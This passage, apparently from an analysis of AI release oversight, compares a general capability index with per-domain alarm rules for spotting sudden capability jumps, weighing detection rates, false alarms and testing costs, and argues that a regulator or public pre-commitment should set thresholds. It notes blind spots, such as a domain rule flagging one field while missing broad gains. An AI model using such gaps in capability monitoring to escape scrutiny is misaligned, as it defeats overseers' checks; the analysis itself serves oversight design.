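| Domain alarms, 4.9 months | 4.2 | 0.8 | 38 | $380 million | $380 million |

The index-only rule catches about 6% of the jumps, hardly more than the 5% it would catch by chance. The stricter domain rule catches more than half of them with no more false alarms than the index-only rule. Because a miss costs fifty times as much as a test, the looser rule has the lowest total cost, even though only about one in ten of its alarms is real. If only one release in 100 had a jump, the stricter domain rule would be cheaper, at about $280 million compared with $470 million for the looser rule.

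The right threshold also depends on who bears the damage from a miss. If the company would bear only $20 million of it, testing would be worth the cost only when the chance of a real jump was above 50%. About 37% of the alarms under the stricter rule are real, so a company that counted only its own costs would ignore them. This is a good reason for a regulator to set the threshold, or at least for the company to commit to one publicly before it sees the results.

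The general index still belongs in the rule because it detects broad gains better. Suppose another model is four months ahead in every field. The general index would be 5 points above trend and would raise an alarm about 80% of the time. The stricter domain rule would raise at least one alarm about 68% of the time if the errors were independent, but on average it would flag only one of the ten fields. The company would then test that field and overlook the other nine.

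Under a combined rule, an alarm in one field leads to fuller tests in that field, and an alarm on the general index leads to fuller tests in every field that has an index and a quick look at those that don't. With the stricter domain threshold, about 10% of ordinary releases would get unnecessary tests, compared with 5% under either rule alone.
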